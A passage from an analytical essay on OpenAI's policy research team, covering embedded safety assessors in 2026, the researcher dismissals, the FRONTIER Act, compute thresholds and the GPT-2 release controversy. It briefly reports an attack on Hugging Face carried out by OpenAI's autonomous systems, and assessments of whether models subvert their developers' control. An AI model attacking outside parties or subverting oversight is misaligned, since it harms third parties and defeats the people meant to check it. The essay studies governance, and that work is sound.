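The authors want auditors to disclose financial ties and to observe a waiting period when they move to or from a company, and they want findings to lapse once the system has changed too much. They have not settled who should pay, which was one of the questions for the task force in 2020. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. That protects METR from one kind of pressure, but an industry of auditors would need to be paid.

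### Embedded assessors and the October dismissals

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. He made the promise after details emerged of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own autonomous systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI soon published principles for outside assessors. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reported that one of them was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

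On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of a "breach of trust" in how they handled sensitive information. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that the three disputed this. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

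Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. These statements don't establish whether he broke a reasonable rule. But auditors need employees who will speak to them frankly, and the dismissals may make others more careful about doing so.

The 2020 report had five lead authors, one of whom was also called Jasmine Wang and did part of the work on it while at OpenAI. The matching name and employer do not establish that she is the researcher OpenAI dismissed.

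On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, an interpretability company. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire would analyse the insides of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked much like contract work.

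Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an unpaid six-week review in which Transluce's staff examine OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and may ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report. Transluce can say publicly what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

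Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders are least able to examine. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo accepted a different restriction. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so.

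Critics accused OpenAI of breaking Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to meet other employees. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

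The dispute grew in December. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Mark Chen said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended, and that talks were continuing. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

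The assessors see more than most outsiders have, including unreleased models and raw reasoning. But they probably fall short of level 2 on the 2026 scale, because each examines a narrow subject and OpenAI controls their access. METR's review earlier in the year was broader but relied more on what the companies chose to supply.

### The federal audit bill

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require audits of the largest developers. According to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), these companies would have to hire independent verification organisations, licensed by the Commerce Department, to continuously assess their governance, monitoring and safeguards. The bill would also require developers to report safety incidents.

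OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill in September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* calls this the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment. The House had not voted on the bill by 17 September. None of the AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor by then, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

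The closest precedent in the team's work is *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), rather than the 2020 report. In it, Clark and Hadfield proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. Hadfield had developed the general idea before working with OpenAI. The bill's licensed verifiers closely resemble these private regulators, but the idea could instead have come from financial auditing, an older and more familiar model.

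Accountants have found that the bill falls short of that standard. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argued that oversight starts too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. Such records are similar to the audit trails in the 2020 report's fifth recommendation.

### From counting compute to legal thresholds

OpenAI's interest in measuring compute began outside the policy research team. In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Amodei led technical research, and Hernandez studied trends in AI progress. Two members of the policy research team, Sastry and Clark, helped write a 2019 addendum that extended the figures back to 1959.

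The 2020 report recommended that at least one laboratory account in great detail for the computing power used in a single project, to help make developers' figures more precise and easier to compare.

Anyone can make a rough estimate from two numbers. For each token, or piece of text, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

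6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

OpenAI put the computation used to train GPT-3 at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, about 32 times as much. A model with ten times GPT-3's parameters and a little over three times its training text would reach that threshold.

This calculation is possible because OpenAI published both numbers in 2020. When it announced GPT-4 three years later, it withheld the model's size and training compute, citing competition and safety. The company moved away from this recommendation while Brundage still worked there.

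Members of the team had more success in arguing that governments should use compute to govern AI. Sastry, Brundage and O'Keefe wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024) with Lennart Heim, Belfield and others. They argued that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large data centres are hard to hide, governments can deny people access to chips, chips and operations can be counted, and very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Governments could use these features to see who is building powerful systems, direct resources towards beneficial projects, and enforce rules. They also warned that careless measures could invade privacy and concentrate power.

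The paper appeared in February 2024, too late to explain the first thresholds. Biden's October 2023 order already required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and EU negotiators had agreed on their threshold in December. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Brundage and O'Keefe had also co-written, in July 2023, may have mattered more. It discussed compute as a way to define the models that need special rules, but many people outside OpenAI were making similar arguments.

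The main objection is that compute is a poor guide to danger. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who had signed the 2020 report, made this case in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Better data and methods let smaller models match larger ones, and some techniques improve a model after training or give it more time to reason when in use. A fixed threshold may therefore miss dangerous models and cover harmless ones. As the price of training falls, the threshold will also cover more developers.

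Two months before Hooker's paper appeared, Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use compute only as a first filter. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. Models above the threshold would face closer examination, and the safeguards they need would depend on the results. Heim was defending an approach he had helped to develop, but the argument answers much of Hooker's objection as long as regulators can change the threshold and examine dangerous models below it.

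EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must test it and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can change the threshold or designate a smaller model. These duties have applied since August 2025. In the United States, the federal reporting threshold ended when Biden's order was revoked, but California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The FRONTIER Act would use the same number and let officials adjust it. All of these rules depend at first on the developer's own count of its operations, which outsiders still have few ways to check.

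## Whether the team's work served the company's interests

OpenAI paid the policy research team's salaries, and some of the team's work clearly helped the company. Critics go further and make three accusations: that the warnings about GPT-2 were advertising, that OpenAI used safety as an excuse to stop sharing models it wanted to sell, and that the team's research gave the company a better reputation than its conduct deserved. These accusations don't depend on one another, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

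### Were the GPT-2 warnings advertising?

Before the February 2019 announcement, OpenAI emailed details to selected journalists, who agreed not to publish until a set time. The Next Web considered this normal practice but thought an accurate headline would have been "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator." Many outlets instead wrote about an AI too dangerous to release. Vincent (2019), in The Verge, cited a headline about an AI so powerful "it must be kept locked up for the good of humanity".

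Academics who worked on language models mostly reacted badly. The next day, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summed up their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to get media attention. François Chollet, who created the widely used programming library Keras, called the release a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine learning research at NVIDIA, called the decision "Malicious BS".

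Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news, gave Vincent more specific objections. He said that people who spread misinformation mostly copy and paste from existing stories, so they don't need a model that writes well, and that spam filters check things like the sender's IP address and recent activity as well as the text. Rao also thought OpenAI had not spent enough time proving that GPT-2 was dangerous, a point Clark more or less conceded in 2024. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also objected in a post on its website that OpenAI was hinting at dangers without a detailed analysis while refusing academics access, which it said carried risks of its own.

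Other critics disliked the presentation more than the decision. Howard said in Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) that OpenAI "did the right thing here, even if they communicated it sub-optimally". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI when it helped build Grover, praised the gradual release in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) but questioned whether it needed so much fanfare.

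Brundage replied to the critics at the time, telling Vincent that people should distinguish OpenAI's statements from what others had written about them. OpenAI had told journalists that the model sometimes broke down and had hoped they would notice this when they tried it. He admitted that OpenAI should have separated GPT-2's abilities more clearly from the risks of later systems.

Shevlane thinks the accusation was hard to avoid. A powerful new capability is both a possible danger and a scientific achievement, so a lab that announces the danger also seems to claim credit for the achievement. University researchers already resented company labs for marketing their papers well and getting more citations. GPT-2 was also a larger version of a familiar design. One researcher joked on Twitter that it was dangerous now because it had beaten the previous best score on a standard test by 0.8.

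This explains why an honest warning would have looked like advertising, but it doesn't help distinguish an honest warning from a dishonest one. Shevlane's interviews with OpenAI staff are more useful for that. Cameron, the senior employee he interviewed, remembered people telling him not to release GPT-2 before the US midterm elections of November 2018, three months before there was any announcement to promote. Cameron also said that withholding the model was partly symbolic, because staff wanted to show that a lab could depart from the usual practice. He recalled thinking "We should try and frame this" after Google researchers wrote in January 2019 that a related model might one day generate realistic long articles.

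Some people at OpenAI wanted attention, at least partly to start a debate about publication norms. The company could also benefit from the attention. It set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft that July. A company about to raise money has reason to want publicity, though there is no direct evidence that coverage of GPT-2 brought in the investment.

GPT-3 is a reasonable test of the advertising theory. By 2020 OpenAI had a much better model and was about to sell it, so dramatic warnings would have been more useful as advertising than in 2019. Instead it published the long, deliberately dull paper that Cameron described, without a blog post. Shevlane found that Google searches for GPT-3 peaked in the week of 19 July, nearly two months after the paper came out, when people with early access to the API had already posted examples of the model writing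 working software. The researchers had wanted little attention, but the company also needed customers for its product.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of AI companies, believes the same people are still using the same method. In 2026, Anthropic put Mythos on general sale about two months after calling it too dangerous to release. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus pointed out that Clark and Dario and Daniela Amodei had all signed the GPT-2 announcement, and accused them of repeating a cycle of "scare, hype, release". He added that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the warnings, and that the company had done nothing before the sale except add some guardrails.

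The order of events proves little, because a staged release is supposed to end in a release. It matters more whether the developer had evidence of danger and used the delay to reduce that danger. OpenAI had little evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous, while Anthropic had working exploits. Marcus also leaves out GPT-3, whose quiet paper Clark and Dario Amodei co-wrote. When OpenAI wrote in March 2025 that it had been too cautious with GPT-2, Marcus told a reporter that this felt like "marketing" as well. Companies can market themselves in both ways, but if warning about a model and playing down an old warning both count as marketing, it is hard to see what a company could do that would count against the theory.

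### Was safety an excuse to stop sharing models?

The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) is an open letter by Hugh Zhang, one of the online magazine's editors. Zhang thanked OpenAI for raising the ethical question and did not call the release a stunt. He worried that 2019 would be the year AI research went from open to closed.

Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He argued that society has to restrict access to the most destructive technologies because knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it, but that people who know photographs can be faked are harder to fool. He considered GPT-2 deceptive, so he thought OpenAI would protect people better by making the model's abilities widely known. He suggested that OpenAI commit to a release date if it still wanted a delay. The Gradient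 also published a rebuttal, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which disputed the idea that access to AI is good in itself.

OpenAI's next move made Zhang's worry look justified. In September 2020, three months after OpenAI opened the GPT-3 API, Microsoft announced an exclusive licence that let it use the underlying model in its own products. Everyone else had to go through the API. Concern about misuse can explain why OpenAI kept the weights from strangers, but not why it made an exception for a major investor instead of, for example, a university group that studied misuse.

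Brian Merchant's report *AI Generated Business*, quoted in the MetaFilter discussion *Moderate apocalypses*, makes a broader version of the charge, arguing that OpenAI presented itself as the only reliable steward of a dangerous technology so that people would trust it when it later sold that technology. Merchant found that OpenAI's talk of AGI tended to coincide with important moments in its fundraising. However, OpenAI has raised money so often that some overlap was likely. The pattern also concerns the company's marketing more than the policy research team's work.

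Cameron told Shevlane that OpenAI had "a slight incentive to try and make some money" from the API. Shevlane leaves open the possibility that the API was mainly a business strategy, with protection against misuse as a bonus. Keeping the weights private serves both purposes, so the decision to build an API fits either motive.

Cases where safety and revenue conflicted would reveal more about OpenAI's motives than the design of the API does. OpenAI learned, for instance, that users of a storytelling application built on GPT-3 were creating sexually explicit stories involving children, and cutting off an application like that costs a company revenue. It would help to know which paying customers OpenAI turned away and how quickly it acted.

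The timing counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour. In its 2018 charter, two years before it had a product, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also released the full GPT-2 model for free in November 2019, after Microsoft had invested. OpenAI gave up little by doing so, since similar models were already online, but a company looking for an excuse to keep its models private could still have withheld this one.

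Members of the team also supported policies that would have weakened OpenAI's commercial position. Clark pressed governments to pay for academics to train very large models, and the team's 2020 report recommended public funding for academic computing. If those academics had published their models' weights, OpenAI's customers would have had a free alternative.

But in March 2021, a few months after leaving OpenAI, Clark criticised Google for lending computers to EleutherAI, a volunteer group trying to copy GPT-3 and release the result for free. He thought this let Google help release a risky kind of model without taking responsibility for it. The criticism fits what he had said about GPT-2, though it also suited someone about to help launch an AI company.

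Other developers' behaviour suggests that OpenAI did not need a safety argument to stop publishing weights. Shevlane noted that by early 2022 many large industry labs had trained big language models and kept them private without publicly explaining why. Commercial motives were probably enough reason to do so. The team may have made withholding weights more respectable, but it is unlikely to have caused the practice.

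Keeping models closed had drawbacks, whatever the motive. According to VentureBeat, Anandkumar warned in 2019 that it would hurt students and academics with the fewest resources while doing little to stop malicious groups from copying a model. The API later eased this problem, but academics still depended on OpenAI for access.

### Did the research give OpenAI cover?

Safety-washing means presenting an activity as safety work when its main effect is to improve a company's image or position. The 2020 report on verifiable claims was partly a response to this danger, so the team knew about it. The question is whether OpenAI still used the team's work this way.

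The clearest evidence concerns OpenAI's lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act. In June 2023 TIME reported, based on European Commission documents, that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the draft while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. In 2022 OpenAI had argued to officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The company told TIME it had given officials an overview of how it deployed GPT-3 safely and had commented on the draft based on that experience.

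Brundage said his team had helped shape how OpenAI deployed its models. If so, the company was supporting its case for lighter rules with practices the team had worked on. OpenAI may have been right that a model's risk depends on how people use it. But officials had few ways to check how well the safeguards worked, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in describing them favourably.

Other evidence concerns the company more than the team. The journalist Karen Hao reported in 2020, after three days at OpenAI's offices and dozens of interviews, that the company was much more secretive and competitive than its public commitments suggested. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have put binding safety duties on developers of the most advanced models. These examples suggest that OpenAI's reputation was better than its conduct, but they don't show how much of that reputation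 came from policy research.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, uses the idea of a costly signal, which is an action that would be expensive for a company that did not mean it and is therefore better evidence of the company's intentions. Delaying a profitable product is a stronger signal than publishing a paper about responsible AI, which costs little. *Decoding Intentions* argues that the GPT-4 system card was useful to researchers but did less to convince people that OpenAI cared about safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it.

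Toner was on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit at the time. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, recounts that Altman berated her for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. She later voted to remove him, so she was hardly neutral about OpenAI either, but the argument about cost holds regardless of who makes it.

Judged this way, the team's record is mixed. Withholding GPT-2 lost OpenAI goodwill among researchers but no sales. External red teaming burdens the company because it takes time and requires giving outsiders early access. Yet Meyer reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch, even though more than 100 outside red teamers had worked on the model.

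The best evidence against the charge would be a case in which the team delayed or changed a profitable release against the company's wishes. The achievements Brundage listed in his post about leaving may have made releases safer, but he did not name a release the team had stopped.

### When the team and the company disagreed

Brundage wrote that he left OpenAI in October 2024 partly because it had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he could not publish on all the topics that mattered to him. He thought some limits were reasonable for a company and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but the limits had become too much for him. He also left because he felt he had already told OpenAI's executives and board much of what he thought they needed to do.

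He also wanted to be less biased. He had tried to be impartial but was sure he had not fully succeeded, and he thought people were right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. He added that when people in the industry say AI is advancing quickly, others often dismiss it as hype. He had faced that accusation over GPT-2, and leaving was one way to make his warnings more believable.

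Brundage's post was friendly to OpenAI. He said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, but he did not think the company's leaders would dispute this, and he still encouraged most people to consider working there. He disclosed that Altman had commented on a draft. OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models for his new work. He had not decided whether to accept, because this might compromise his independence or appear to.

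Meyer suggests a less friendly explanation. Brundage's job once covered safety testing and current policy but had narrowed to preparing for AGI. OpenAI had also hired senior policy staff with backgrounds in government and politics, including Anna Makanju, a former Obama administration official, and Chris Lehane, a veteran political operative. Meyer speculates that the final straw was losing the economists when OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team, but Brundage did not respond to his questions.

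These changes are hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI valued the team mainly for improving the company's image. Keeping a small research team would have cost little, and disbanding it brought bad press. But by 2024 the company had more conventional ways to influence governments, and the team may have become less useful or more awkward to keep. The changes may also have been part of an ordinary reorganisation.

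The disagreement became public in March 2025. In a post called *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, the only way to practise for AGI was to treat current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. The company now expected gradual progress and preferred to release systems, learn from how people used them and improve the safeguards.

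Brundage accused OpenAI of rewriting history in posts on X, which Nolan (2025) quotes in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. He said the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with the gradual approach OpenAI now favoured, and that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden jump. He feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof that would let it "just keep shipping" unless people with concerns had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

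Shevlane's interviews, conducted years before this argument, support parts of both accounts. Staff treated GPT-2 partly as practice for later systems. Cameron said OpenAI had to start changing publication norms while doing so seemed like "a big joke", or it would not be ready in five years, when it would matter. He also spoke of "discontinuous jumps in capability", so OpenAI did not invent that way of thinking in 2025. But his stated reason for acting early was that progress was fast, and fast progress does not require a sudden jump to AGI. OpenAI's announcement was also about misuse of text generators.

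Brundage was right that OpenAI had released the model in steps and learned from them, though the company chose that plan only after the announcement. He also had a stake in the argument, since he had helped run the release and was now campaigning for more caution.

Brundage's behaviour counts against the idea that he cared mainly about OpenAI's image. He defended caution in 2019, when it brought the company attention, and again in 2025, when it was inconvenient for the company. He also gave up what he called his dream job, partly to speak more freely. This is much better evidence about Brundage than about his colleagues. Shevlane noted in 2022 that the safety researchers who left in late 2020 had not publicly criticised OpenAI, although many onlookers assumed they objected to its commercial turn. Their silence means little either way, because until May 2024 departing employees had to sign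 agreements never to disparage OpenAI in order to keep their vested equity.

The team's work could have shielded OpenAI from scrutiny even if its researchers had good motives. A company probably gains more credibility from researchers who believe what they write than from ones who don't, and it can cite their work in lobbying even if they disagree with its position. To measure that effect, one would need to know whether officials in Brussels and Washington trusted OpenAI more, or regulated it more lightly, because of the team's work.
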